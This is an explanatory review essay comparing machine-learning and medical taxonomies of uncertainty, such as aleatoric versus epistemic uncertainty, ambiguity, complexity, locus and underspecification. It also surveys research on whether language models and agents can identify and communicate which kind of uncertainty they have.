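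More data can make a program more uncertain. When Alamri and colleagues trained a flexible network on few examples, its predictions were overconfident and often far from the true probabilities. As they added examples, the predictions became less confident and more accurate. Low uncertainty is therefore evidence of good predictions only if someone has compared the predictions with real outcomes.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision someone has to make. They define uncertainty as the loss a person should expect, given her beliefs, if she makes the best choice available. The measure then depends on how she scores errors. If the loss is the squared error of a forecast, uncertainty is the variance, which is 0.25 for a 50% chance and 0.09 for a 90% chance. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, uncertainty is the entropy.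 The reducible part is how much a particular plan for collecting data would lower the expected loss. This definition removes much of the confusion, but it requires specifying both the decision and the plan, which the developer of a general chatbot can rarely do in advance.

### Can researchers measure the two parts separately?

Even a clear definition of the two parts is of little practical use if nobody can estimate them separately. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 methods of estimating uncertainty on programs that classify photographs. For the twelve methods to which the standard formula applied, they used it to calculate both parts for each photograph. They then used rank correlation to check whether the two parts ranked the photographs in a similar order, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

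On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On a smaller collection, they were at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods. The parts meant to measure different things therefore gave nearly the same information.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because photographs that are hard to classify are also rarer in the training data. The researchers used a related formula to estimate that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45. The arithmetic of the standard formula probably increases the correlation further. If the average forecast is 99%, the total entropy is only 0.08 bits and neither part can exceed that, so both are low for every photograph the program classifies with high confidence.

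A deeper difficulty with the division, as Kirchhof and colleagues note, is that when a program lacks knowledge, its estimate of how much chance is involved is also uncertain. A program with data on only three patients with a rare disease, two of whom recovered, cannot determine whether the chance of recovery is 50% or 90%, so it cannot determine whether the next patient's outcome is mostly luck.

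Aldomà and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller experiment. They trained five networks on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on a mixture of similar photographs and pictures of house numbers. The networks had never seen house numbers, so epistemic uncertainty should have been higher for those pictures than for the familiar photographs, but it was not consistently higher. The two parts of the uncertainty rose together. They also showed that disagreement between networks has an upper limit that depends on the number of networks, and that it is low whenever all the networks are confidently wrong.

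These results count against the formula more than against the distinction. Mucsányi and colleagues reduced the correlation to 0.15 by pairing two separate methods, an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a photograph lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis estimates were unrelated to how much human labellers disagreed about a photograph, and were the best at detecting distorted images. However, the researchers had trained the method on distortions of the same strength, and its advantage disappeared when they made the distortions stronger.

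The tests are also imperfect. Mucsányi and colleagues treated disagreement between human labellers as the true aleatoric uncertainty, but people may disagree about a dog's breed because some don't know the breeds. The usual tests of epistemic uncertainty include detecting unfamiliar data and choosing useful training examples. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues showed that the best strategies for these tasks do not match the scores researchers commonly use for epistemic uncertainty. A poor result on such a test may therefore mean that the test and the score measure different things.

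### A proof that the usual definition and measure conflict

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty is inconsistent with the usual measure. The proof uses an abstract example, but a medical version has the same structure. Suppose a drug works for half of adults, at random. In children it either always works or never works, depending on an unknown fact about their biology, and the two possibilities are equally likely. A doctor asks a program that has only adult records whether the drug will work for a child.

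The program's best forecast is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Anyone who knew the biological fact would know the answer, so the formula counts the whole bit as epistemic and none of it as aleatoric. But outcomes in adults are random whatever the fact is, so a million more adult records would leave the forecast for the child at 50%. The outcome in a single treated child would be enough to determine the answer.

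If epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more training data removes, this bit is not epistemic. With only two categories, it must then be aleatoric, but the formula sets aleatoric uncertainty to zero, so no classification can satisfy both the definition and the formula. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can remove and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove.

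The argument also works when the outcomes in children are partly random. If the drug works for either 10% or 90% of children, the epistemic part is 0.53 bits, as in the middle row of the table, and adult records still do not reduce it. Observing treated children does reduce it, and by Young's formula, less than 0.01 bits would remain on average after ten children.

The records may include a few children, so Young also considered a mix of the two groups. If one record in 1,000 is a child's, at least a quarter of the 0.53 bits remains on average after 780 records. The problem can therefore occur even when some of the data is relevant, although it shrinks as the relevant share grows. Real records of adults would also usually reveal something about children. The proof shows that the definition and the measure can conflict, but not how often they do.

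Young tested ensembles on a simulated version of the 10% and 90% problem. The correct epistemic part was 0.53 bits throughout. Eight small networks disagreed by about 0.33 bits early in training, but by only 0.0005 bits at the end. Each had learned that 50% was the safest forecast, without learning which possibility was true, so they all agreed and the formula classified almost the whole bit as aleatoric. A user would have concluded that the outcome was pure chance, even though observing a few children would have improved the forecast a lot.

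Ensembles can also go wrong when many solutions fit the training data. Young showed for a simple type of model that the disagreement between the networks then depends on how widely the developer spreads their random starting values. The disagreement can be much too high or much too low, for reasons unrelated to what the networks have learned.

New information can also create epistemic uncertainty. In a simplified version of another of Young's examples, two tossed coins lie under separate cups, and a player has to guess how the right one landed. Looking at the left coin would not help her, so uncertainty about it contributes nothing to the epistemic part. Then someone tells her that the coins match. Her forecast is still 50%, but looking at the left coin would now settle the question, so the epistemic part has risen from 0 to 1 bit.

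### The defence: reducible by what?

Defenders of the split can reply that "reducible" never meant reducible by more of the same data, and Young accepts that the conflict disappears if any data at all may count. But many systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data of the same sort, and researchers often validate their uncertainty estimates by showing that they shrink as the dataset grows. Both practices depend on the narrower definition, even if the people who follow them would not defend it.

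Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier defend the distinction more fully in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (2026). Hüllermeier also co-wrote the 2019 survey. As Alamri and colleagues describe the defence, uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a stated setup, which specifies what may change. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another. On this view, critics have found faults in particular formulas or in unstated assumptions, but not in the distinction itself.

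This resolves Young's example. The uncertainty about the child is irreducible if the program may use only adult records, and reducible if it may also use records of children. Both statements are true, and they conflict only when someone leaves out the setup. Alamri and colleagues agree that the terms make sense under this condition, and they want researchers to name the resource that would reduce the uncertainty. The examples above involve four such resources:

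| What may change | What it can remove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More cases of the same sort | Error from having few examples | More patients with a rare disease |
| Cases of a different sort | A gap in what the data cover | Treated children, when all records are of adults |
| A more flexible model | Error from a model that is too simple | A curve in place of a straight line |
| An extra measurement | Differences between cases that look alike | A scan that shows whether a tendon is torn |

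Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen described a similar idea in 2009, and other researchers have reached it independently of this debate. For example, *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026), on systems that change over time, also makes the classification depend on the task and modelling assumptions.

Physics limits how far this relative view can go. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) contrasts a die roll with radioactive decay. The roll is random only to someone who does not track the die's exact motion, but the decay is random by physical law, so no better model could predict it. "Aleatoric" therefore covers both what nobody can predict in principle and what a particular model cannot predict. Chance in medicine is often more like the die roll, as with the severe reactions to allopurinol.

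The defence makes the split coherent by letting the label depend on the setup, but a user told only that "this uncertainty is aleatoric" then cannot tell whether the outcome is random or the developers ruled out data that would have helped. Uncertainty about the meaning of "kichwa", for example, would become aleatoric for a program that is not allowed to look up words. The defence also does not improve the estimates of the two parts, which can still be almost identical or depend on how developers trained the networks.

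Stating the setup does not help with possibilities that nobody has thought of. Before 2020, no set of plausible diagnoses included VEXAS syndrome, so models trained on medical records could all have given the same wrong diagnosis and shown no epistemic uncertainty. Several researchers have proposed a further category for such cases. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) discusses ontological uncertainty, which arises when an analysis leaves out something that matters, however careful its calculations. Aldomà and colleagues add domain uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether a case falls within the range of cases the model was trained on. A program can estimate this without listing every possible diagnosis, but it may miss a new disease if the patient's data look ordinary.

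### Where the split remains useful

The best reason to keep the split is that it helps decide what data to collect. Suppose a hospital is training a program to read scans and can pay experts to label 100 more. The program's forecast is 50% both for a group of blurred scans and for a group showing a rare condition. If several models all forecast 50% for the blurred scans, more labels will probably not help. If some models forecast 10% and others 90% for the rare condition, labels can show which of them are right. Total uncertainty is the same for both groups, so only the disagreement between models shows which scans are worth labelling.

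Researchers call this active learning, and even critics accept that the split has value here. Kirchhof and colleagues say that the two terms still matter in training and convey the rough purpose of a method, if researchers define them. Bickford Smith and colleagues explain that the disagreement score may be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, but it can still be useful for choosing data because it approximates how much the next few examples would teach the model about its own settings. Choosing data this way can still waste effort, because what the model learns about its settings may not improve the prediction that matters. Given Young's results, the hospital should also consider where the scans come from, since no number of scans from adults may resolve a question about children.

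A similar choice arises in a chatbot conversation, but the setup keeps changing because the chatbot can search for a study, or ask a question when the user has left something out (underspecification). Kirchhof and colleagues, applying the engineers' 2009 argument, say the uncertainty can count as epistemic while the chatbot is still gathering information and as aleatoric once it stops. If the chatbot then finds another useful question to ask, the same uncertainty becomes epistemic again.

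## Where do the two classifications agree and where do they differ?

The medical taxonomy sorts the doubts of people who have to make a decision, while machine learning's two categories sort the reasons a program's prediction may be wrong. Both include uncertainty that comes from chance and from missing information. Only the medical taxonomy covers how hard the information is to understand, what someone is unsure about and who is unsure.

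| Medical taxonomy | Closest category in the two-way split | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Aleatoric | Aleatoric uncertainty also includes noise and disagreement in the data |
| Ambiguity | Epistemic | Ambiguity is a fault in the available evidence, while epistemic uncertainty is a gap in what the model has learned |
| Complexity | None | A program can process many interacting causes that a person cannot follow |
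| Issue | None | Researchers choose what the program predicts before they measure its uncertainty |
| Locus | None | The split considers only the model's uncertainty |

### Chance and missing knowledge

Probability and aleatoric uncertainty are the closest match, because both refer to chance. But the two classifications differ when experts disagree. Suppose a hospital trains a program on scans that radiologists have labelled, and for one sort of scan 60% of the labels are "tumour" and 40% are "no tumour". The program learns to predict a 60% chance of a tumour, and more such labels won't change that. Under the standard formula, nearly all of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty are then aleatoric. In the medical taxonomy, disagreement among experts is ambiguity, and a doctor might order a biopsy to find out whether there is a tumour.

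Ambiguity and epistemic uncertainty overlap, but either can occur without the other. If large trials have settled a question but a chatbot's training barely covered them, the chatbot has epistemic uncertainty although the evidence is not ambiguous. The evidence is ambiguous when the only two trials of a treatment disagree, and more reading would not help a chatbot that has already learned everything in both. This uncertainty may also count as epistemic, depending on whether the setup allows for a new trial.

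### Complexity and issue

A program can easily store the 32 chances of benefit that could overwhelm the woman with breast cancer, so the two-way split has no category for her difficulty. Complexity can still affect the program in other ways. It may have data on too few patients for each combination, which is epistemic uncertainty, or it may be too simple to represent how the causes interact, which researchers classify in different ways.

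Other writers on medicine use "complexity" for something that nobody can remove. Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine*, list the course of diabetes as intrinsically unpredictable because it depends on many interacting factors, such as diet and stress. *Manifestations and implications of uncertainty for improving healthcare systems*, an analysis based on complexity science, argues that information can often reduce uncertainty but cannot eliminate it. These writers are concerned with how hard something is to predict, and Han and colleagues with how hard it is to understand. A decision aid can help a patient understand what affects his diabetes without making its course more predictable.

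Researchers could partly make up for the missing issue dimension by applying the two-way split to several outcomes. For the man considering prostate surgery, a program could predict whether the operation will help, whether the hospital will postpone it and whether he will lose sexual function, but it could not predict from records what that loss would mean to him.

*States of Uncertainty, Risk–Benefit Assessment and Early Clinical Research* (Schnarr and Mertz, 2022) classifies uncertainty by whether people know what could happen, how likely it is, and how good or bad it would be. If a treatment is certain to cause infertility, the entropy of that outcome is 0 bits, but a man of 25 may still have no idea how much it will matter to him at 35.

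### Reducible by whom, and when?

Han and colleagues treat complexity as reducible but probability and ambiguity as irreducible for the patient who must decide. Machine learning researchers usually treat uncertainty from missing knowledge as the reducible kind, so the two fields seem to contradict each other about ambiguity.

As in Young's example of the child and the adult records, most of the contradiction disappears once researchers in each field state who can reduce the uncertainty, and by when. Medical researchers consider what a patient can do before she decides, while machine learning researchers consider what a developer can do with more data, often without a deadline.

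Suppose the woman with breast cancer must decide within two weeks, but it will take three years for a trial to show whether her chance of benefit is 10% or 30%. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity, but for her it is irreducible. Complexity can be reducible for the patient but not for researchers. A nurse with a decision aid may help her understand her options in an afternoon, but no researcher can reduce the number of causes that affect her tumour.

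Even when someone can resolve the ambiguity, most of the uncertainty may remain. If 10% and 30% are equally likely, her estimate is 20% and her total uncertainty is 0.72 bits. Learning the true chance would remove only about 0.05 bits on average, but it could still change her decision. If she would accept the side effects only for a chance of at least 15%, she would choose treatment at 20% and refuse it at 10%. The number of bits does not show how much the missing knowledge matters to her.

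Han has also remarked that all uncertainty may be epistemic. In one sense this is true, because being uncertain always means not knowing something. *It's all in your head* (2026) similarly argues that probabilities are rational degrees of belief, even when the uncertainty comes from chance. Schnarr and Mertz separate a state of uncertainty from its causes, so uncertainty can be epistemic and still be caused by chance. A woman with a 20% chance of benefiting from a treatment does not know whether it will help her, and the cause of her ignorance is chance. What she can do about it depends on the cause, so the distinction remains useful even if every state of uncertainty is epistemic.

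### Words that change meaning between fields

In the two-way split, "epistemic" refers to what a model has not learned. In Han's remark, it covers any lack of knowledge, including not knowing how a coin will land. Researchers in science communication often use it for doubt about facts that someone could in principle know, such as the current unemployment rate. In this sense, the true rate remains epistemically uncertain even if a model has learned every published estimate.

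The meaning of "ambiguity" varies even more. In the medical taxonomy, it means that information about a risk is missing, imprecise, unreliable or conflicting. Researchers who study language processing usually mean that a question has several possible readings. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) associates such questions with aleatoric uncertainty. Schnarr and Mertz use the word when people know what could happen and how likely it is, but not whether it would be good or bad.

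*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) matches "model uncertainty" to epistemic uncertainty and "data uncertainty" to aleatoric uncertainty. But *The frame problem in quantitative practice* lists the similar term "model-form uncertainty" as a name for doubt about whether an analysis has the right variables and categories. A chatbot user may take "model uncertainty" to mean only that the chatbot is unsure, for whatever reason. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* uses "ontological uncertainty" to mean that the analysis may have left out something important, while Atf and colleagues use it in a nearly opposite sense, for events that are unpredictable by nature.

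A chatbot can avoid these problems by saying in ordinary words why it is uncertain. "The two trials disagree" and "You haven't told me what your scan showed" are clear to people inside and outside these fields.

### Who is uncertain in a conversation with a chatbot?

In a chatbot conversation, the user and the model take the places of patient and clinician, and each can lack information that the other has. The state of human knowledge also matters, for the same reason that a trainee needs to know whether a specialist could answer her question. Finding out who is uncertain also shows who could help, as with the man's sore shoulder:

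| Who has the missing information | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The user | What his scan showed | The chatbot asks him |
| The model | How recovery from a torn tendon usually goes | The chatbot tells him |
| Researchers, but not the user or the model | The results of a trial published last month | The chatbot searches for them |
| Nobody yet, but a test could provide it | Whether the tendon is torn, if he has not had a scan | He asks a doctor whether he needs one |
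| Nobody, and no test can provide it in time | Which of two treatments works better, if nobody has compared them | The chatbot says so and helps him choose without knowing |

Someone using the two-way split could call every gap in this table epistemic, because some source of information could in principle fill each one. But the man could not tell from that label whether to answer a question, wait for a search or see a doctor.

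Developers who borrow the locus dimension would need to define it carefully. *It's okay to not know …*, a study of training for clinical teachers, describes the locus as the person to whom the uncertainty relates, which could mean either the person who is unsure or the person the doubt is about. When a doctor wonders how surgery will affect a patient's marriage, the doctor is unsure and the doubt is about the patient. For a chatbot, recording who is unsure is more useful, because the next step depends on who has the information.

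Atf and colleagues also include the user in their account of medical language models, but as a cause of uncertainty, along with the data, the model and the context. A clinician who misreads a chatbot's answer adds to the uncertainty in their sense, even if she feels sure she has understood it. A developer can learn from their list where errors can enter but not who is aware of them.

The locus of uncertainty is harder to trace when several AI agents work together. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps and can use tools such as a search engine. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent that accepts another's confident claim inherits the uncertainty behind it, often without any record of where that uncertainty came from. One agent might read a small trial and report that physiotherapy works, and another might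 write the reply to the man. The reply would then give no sign that the trial was small. Agents with similar training may also make the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence.

### Underspecification and how to remove it

Kirchhof and colleagues proposed treating underspecification as a kind of uncertainty in its own right. A user may leave out a fact, such as the country in "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" Or the task itself may be unclear. Someone who pastes in a rental contract could want a summary, a translation or a warning about unfair terms. If t stands for a possible task and x for the conversation so far, the probability of a reply y is

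P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | t) P(t | x) dt.

This is an average over the possible tasks, weighted by how likely each one is. The 70% estimate for the shoulder was the same kind of average, taken over two possible scan results.

Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study that found ambiguities of this kind in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google searches. They argue that developers cannot solve the problem with more training data, because even data containing the release date in every country would not show which country the user means.

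Researchers do not agree on where underspecification belongs in the two-way split. Lin and colleagues describe aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible noise or ambiguity in the task, and give an underspecified instruction as an example. But they recommend asking for clarification, which would reduce the uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) follows Kirchhof and colleagues in separating underspecification from gaps in the model's knowledge. It also warns that agents tend to be overconfident, and an overconfident agent may not ask when it should.

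Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, turn underspecification into a quantity. They divide a prediction's expected loss into three parts:

total = specification + residual aleatoric + epistemic.

The specification part is how much the average loss of the best possible forecast would fall if the user completed the request. The residual aleatoric part is the loss that would then remain. The epistemic part is the extra loss from using the program's actual forecast instead of the best one possible without clarification.

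For the man with the sore shoulder, a scan result would remove 0.15 bits of uncertainty on average, which is the specification part. The 0.73 bits that would remain are the residual aleatoric part. If the chatbot said 80% instead of the best forecast of 70%, its error would add 0.04 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

The chatbot can remove the specification part by asking for the scan result, and its developer can reduce the epistemic part by improving the model. Neither step reduces the residual part, so Vashurin and colleagues say that a program can avoid it only by declining to predict. Declining prevents errors, but the man still has to decide what to do about his shoulder, so the medical advice to weigh the odds and plan for failure is more useful to him.

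Researchers can also label the same calculation differently. Earlier researchers used a single model and called the part of the uncertainty that clarification removes "aleatoric" and the remainder "epistemic". Vashurin and colleagues object that the remainder may be pure chance, as it would be in the shoulder example if the chatbot's figures were perfect.

Vashurin and colleagues tested whether their specification score could detect incomplete questions by measuring how often an incomplete question scored higher than a complete one. Guessing would give 50%. When they compared 1,000 questions with damaged versions, the specification score achieved 77% to 79% in three setups, while the other two parts achieved at most 58%. Ordinary total uncertainty, calculated without any clarifications, achieved 73% to 78%, so the new score added little on this test. It made more difference on 1,971 separate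 questions, some ambiguous and some not, where it achieved 60% to 67% and ordinary total uncertainty was no better than guessing.

The medical taxonomy can already represent a missing fact. The version for genome sequencing counts gaps in a patient's medical or family history as clinical ambiguity, and the locus shows whether the patient could fill the gap. An unclear task fits the taxonomy less well. A general chatbot needs a category for not knowing what the user wants done, but the medical taxonomy did not need one because a person who asks a doctor about a rash usually wants to know what it is and how to treat it.

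Kirchhof and colleagues made two further proposals for interactive agents. In one, which they call interactive learning, the agent asks questions that would improve its answer to the current user. It must consider what the user is likely to know and how many questions they will tolerate. If it asks nothing, it must either cover every possibility in a long, vague answer or silently assume the missing facts. They cite a test in which the best model, a version of GPT-3.5, identified ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. That model is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots.

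They also propose that when the agent answers while still uncertain, it should state the competing possibilities, why it is unsure between them and what could settle the question. The explanation must reflect the model's actual uncertainty, not just repeat possibilities that often appear in similar texts. They accept that a calibrated number is better when another program reads the output, since a program can easily compare a number with a threshold.

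They also consider the objection that developers could simply train chatbots on recorded conversations, such as customer service calls. This could work for standard exchanges, but a chatbot might ask for an account number the customer has already given, because that question is common in the recordings.

### Can a chatbot be aware of its ignorance?

Han, Klein and Arora define uncertainty as a perception of ignorance. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, a systematic review, found similar descriptions of diagnostic uncertainty as a perception or emotional response that varies with a clinician's training, experience and tolerance of risk. Nobody knows whether a language model perceives anything. If uncertainty requires conscious experience, researchers cannot say whether a chatbot is ever uncertain, so the taxonomy clearly applies to the chatbot's users but may not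 apply to the chatbot itself.

A functional definition avoids this problem. Under it, a system is aware of a gap if it has an internal signal that is stronger when the system is likely to be wrong and that affects what the system does, for example by leading it to search or ask a question. A chatbot that hedges every answer equally does not qualify, nor does one whose word probabilities would reveal its errors to a researcher but never influence its replies.

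Whether a system meets this definition can depend on the task. Lin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions and could judge whether their own claims were valid. In their own tests on tasks of up to 50 steps, agents' stated confidence did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the step number. A model may therefore be aware of its ignorance, in this functional sense, in an exam but not in a long task.

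The functional definition leaves out dread and hope, which help explain why some patients prefer to stay uncertain. The omission matters little for classifying a chatbot's gaps in knowledge, but the chatbot still needs to consider its user's feelings of dread and hope. The definition keeps meta-ignorance, which occurs when a chatbot is wrong and no internal signal indicates the error.

### When the question leaves out what matters

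Doubt about whether someone has framed a problem correctly is hard to fit into either scheme. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* illustrates this with the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed. In that account, the engineers' analysis did not give enough weight to how the seals behaved at temperatures outside the range of their data. Leaving a factor out of an analysis does not widen its error bars.

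The man with the sore shoulder asks whether physiotherapy will heal his tendon, but his pain may come from his neck. If it does, the chatbot's 70% could be irrelevant to him even if it is well calibrated for people with tendon injuries. The two-way split could miss this, as it could have missed VEXAS syndrome before 2020. In the medical taxonomy, this would be meta-ignorance if neither he nor the chatbot had considered his neck.

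*The frame problem in quantitative practice* argues that nobody can check a frame using only what is inside it, and that something new has to come from another point of view. A conversation can sometimes provide that other view. The man may be thinking only about his tendon, while the chatbot has learned that neck problems can cause shoulder pain. It could ask whether moving his neck makes the pain worse. He may also know something the chatbot has not considered, such as a recent fall. The article recommends imagining in advance that a plan has failed, and asking critics to challenge it. These methods can uncover some omissions, but they cannot show that none are left.

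### A headache and a deposit

Suppose one person tells a chatbot that she has had a headache for three weeks and asks whether it is serious. Another asks whether his landlord may keep his deposit. Neither gives any details. The medical taxonomy would sort their uncertainties like this:

| | Headache | Deposit |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | A small share of people with these symptoms have a dangerous cause | Similar disputes can end differently |
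| **Ambiguity** | Nobody has examined her, so information about her risk is missing | The tenant's photographs conflict with the landlord's account |
| **Complexity** | Stress, poor sleep and painkillers may all contribute | The lease, national law and local rules may all apply |
| **Scientific issue** | What is causing the headache | None, though the legal rules have a similar role |
| **Practical issue** | How soon she can see a doctor | How to make a claim |
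| **Personal issue** | Whether she can keep working | Whether he needs a reference from the landlord |
| **Locus** | She knows her symptoms, and a doctor may be able to find the cause | The tenant has the lease, and the landlord has the repair bills |

A reply to the first question that used only the two-way split could read: "It is probably not serious, but I am not certain. Part of the uncertainty is chance, because people with the same symptoms can have different causes. The rest comes from gaps in what I have learned about long-lasting headaches. I suggest seeing a doctor if it continues." Much of the uncertainty attributed to chance here comes from missing information that she could supply in a minute.

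A reply based on the medical taxonomy could read: "Most headaches like this are not dangerous, but after three weeks it's worth seeing a doctor. You need emergency help now if it began suddenly and severely, followed a head injury, or comes with fever and a stiff neck, confusion, weakness or loss of vision. How often do you take painkillers? Taking them often can keep a headache going, and stress or poor sleep can add to it. I can't tell from here what is causing yours, but an examination may show it. Is anything making it hard to get an appointment or to keep working?"

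This reply is more useful, but only partly because of the taxonomy. An ordinary medical checklist would supply the warning signs, and a chatbot should give them before it classifies anything. The taxonomy adds a reminder to ask about the appointment and her work, and to say that an examination could provide the information the chatbot lacks.

For the deposit, a reply based on the two-way split could read: "He probably can't keep all of it. I am unsure partly because similar disputes can end differently, and partly because I may not know the law where you live." This at least suggests checking the law, but it does not ask where the tenant lives or what reason the landlord gave.

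The other reply could read: "That depends on where you live and why he is keeping it. In many places a landlord can deduct unpaid rent and the cost of damage beyond normal wear, but must return the rest by a deadline. Which city are you in, and what reason did he give? I can look up the rules. If you and he disagree about the condition of the flat, your photographs and his repair bills will matter, and I can't predict how a court would weigh them. I can also explain how to make a claim. Do you need a reference from him? That might affect how you approach this."

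Source and locus therefore remain useful outside medicine, as do practical and personal issues, but "scientific issue" needs a broader name, such as "facts and rules". The deposit also involves a doubt that neither scheme handles well. Two judges could agree on every fact about a worn carpet and still disagree on whether it shows "normal wear", because the phrase has no exact boundary. Smithson's general taxonomy of ignorance includes a category for this, vagueness, but the medical taxonomy does not list it among its sources of uncertainty.

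### The case for and against borrowing the taxonomy

One reason to borrow the medical taxonomy is that it covers problems that no estimate of a model's error can reveal, such as a tenant's need for a reference or a patient's trouble getting an appointment. A chatbot could use the categories to decide what to ask, then mention only the uncertainties that affect the user's next step. Mentioning every category could overwhelm users, just as it could overwhelm a doctor's patients.

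The taxonomy also links each uncertainty to a response. Machine learning researchers are already building similar links. Vashurin and colleagues attach an action to each part of their formula, and Lin and colleagues pair missing knowledge with retrieval and unreliable tools with verification. But these responses mainly improve the system's answer. They do not cover when the system should help a user understand a complicated choice or decide what matters to her.

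The medical categories arguably overlap. *General Practitioners' Experiences of, and Responses to, Uncertainty in Prostate Cancer Screening* sorts doctors' doubts about screening by source and issue. Its complex scientific issues include the fact that the benefits and risks can depend on assumptions about a patient's values, which another researcher might reasonably call a personal issue. The overlap does little harm if both labels lead the doctor to ask about the patient's values, but it matters if one leads her to search for more studies. The two-way split has a similar problem, since the standard estimates of its two parts can be almost identical.

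The lack of an agreed measure is a more serious objection. If uncertainty is a perception, two doctors with the same evidence can have different amounts of it, and no formula for complexity or personal issues would settle which amount is right. But researchers may not need an agreed measure to test a chatbot. They can delete a fact from a complete question and see whether the chatbot asks for it. The damaged questions that Vashurin and colleagues used have a known right answer of this kind. Personal issues are harder to test because researchers would first have to learn from users what worried them.

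Han, Klein and Arora designed their categories for clinics, and the deposit example suggests that most of them work elsewhere with small changes. But AI agents also have problems that patients and doctors rarely think of as kinds of uncertainty. Lin and colleagues add categories for unreliable tools, errors that build up over many steps and false agreement between agents. They show that reliable confidence at each step is not enough to predict whether a whole task will succeed. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each of two steps, multiplying the figures gives a 25% chance of completing both. But the true chance is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and 0% if one succeeds only when the other fails. A developer could describe an unreliable tool as a case of ambiguity, but would need a new category for how errors at different steps are related.

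## Can a language model tell which kind of uncertainty it has?

Naming the kind of uncertainty helps only if the model names the right one. Suppose the chatbot tells the man with the sore shoulder that his 70% reflects chance, when it is unsure because he hasn't mentioned his scan. He will then plan around odds that mentioning the scan could have changed, and a plain "I'm not sure" might have served him better.

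### Patterns in repeated answers

In *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*, Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) divide the uncertainty in AI answers into outcome variability (aleatoric), model uncertainty (epistemic) and prompt ambiguity (underspecification). They recommend that the model give a range when outcomes vary, say it doesn't know or look up the answer when it lacks knowledge, and ask the user to clarify or give each plausible answer when the question is unclear.

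To test whether these kinds of uncertainty leave different traces in a model's output, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 questions that each isolated one kind. They asked for the cargo space of a real SUV without saying whether the rear seats were up or down, the cargo space of a car that doesn't exist, and the delivery time between two places. For comparison, they asked for the length of a well-documented car.

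They tried four signals. The probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to its answer did not separate the kinds, since a single number can be low for any reason. Asking for 25 guesses in one reply did not work well either, because the guesses sometimes spread out evenly even for the well-documented car. The probabilities of the five likeliest tokens (words or parts of words, in this case numbers) were more informative. So were 25 separate answers at a higher "temperature", a setting that makes the choice of words more random. These two signals showed roughly the same patterns:

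| Question | Typical pattern |
|---|---|
| Real SUV, seats not specified | Two peaks |
| Car that doesn't exist | Low and flat |
| Delivery time | A hump around the expected time |
| Well-documented car | One sharp peak |

With the five likeliest tokens, the SUV questions produced two answers only about half the time. The separate answers did so more consistently.

This was a demonstration on a model that is now several generations old. The researchers described the patterns but did not measure how often someone could use them to identify the kind of uncertainty. Every answer was also a number, and yes-or-no questions don't produce such shapes to compare. Two peaks can also have other causes, such as two websites listing different figures for the same car.

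*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) presents a method that infers the source of a model's uncertainty from ten answers to the same question. To check these inferences, the researchers clarified each question and measured how much the model's uncertainty fell. It fell most where the method had attributed the uncertainty to an unclear question, less where it had found both an unclear question and a knowledge gap, and least where it had found only a knowledge gap. The inferences were therefore informative on average, though any one could be wrong.

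*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) adds a cause of uncertainty that has no counterpart in medicine. Chatbot software usually picks each word partly at random, so answers to the same question can differ because of the software's settings. Identifying this cause is useful to developers, who can change the settings, but not to users. It still matters for any method that counts disagreements between answers, because some disagreements come only from the settings.

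### Signals inside the model

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They sorted words of doubt and certainty into four categories: vagueness (which they call ambiguity), incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each category, they found the direction of internal activity for the words of doubt and subtracted the direction for the words of certainty. This let them measure how strongly each category was present at each point in the model's reasoning, without training the model or using information about which answers were right.

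The models seem to represent some of these differences. The researchers compared prompts with and without conflicting evidence, and the difference in internal activity matched words such as "controversial", though the prompts never named the category. Pushing the activity along their four directions could make models answer hesitantly and with less confidence, even on simple questions. Their overall score, which also used the model's word probabilities, predicted wrong answers better than established methods. But predicting errors well does not establish that the category is right. The scheme also has no category for chance, so it might detect that trials of physiotherapy disagree, but not that the man's recovery depends on luck.

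Only people with access to a model's internals can use this method. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that most leading models do not consistently provide even word probabilities, and that repeated sampling takes too much computation in long tasks. A user may therefore have to rely on the model's stated confidence. In the paper's test on customer-service tasks, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 stated their confidence as they worked. When one successful task and one failed task were picked at random, the successful one had the higher stated confidence 52% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

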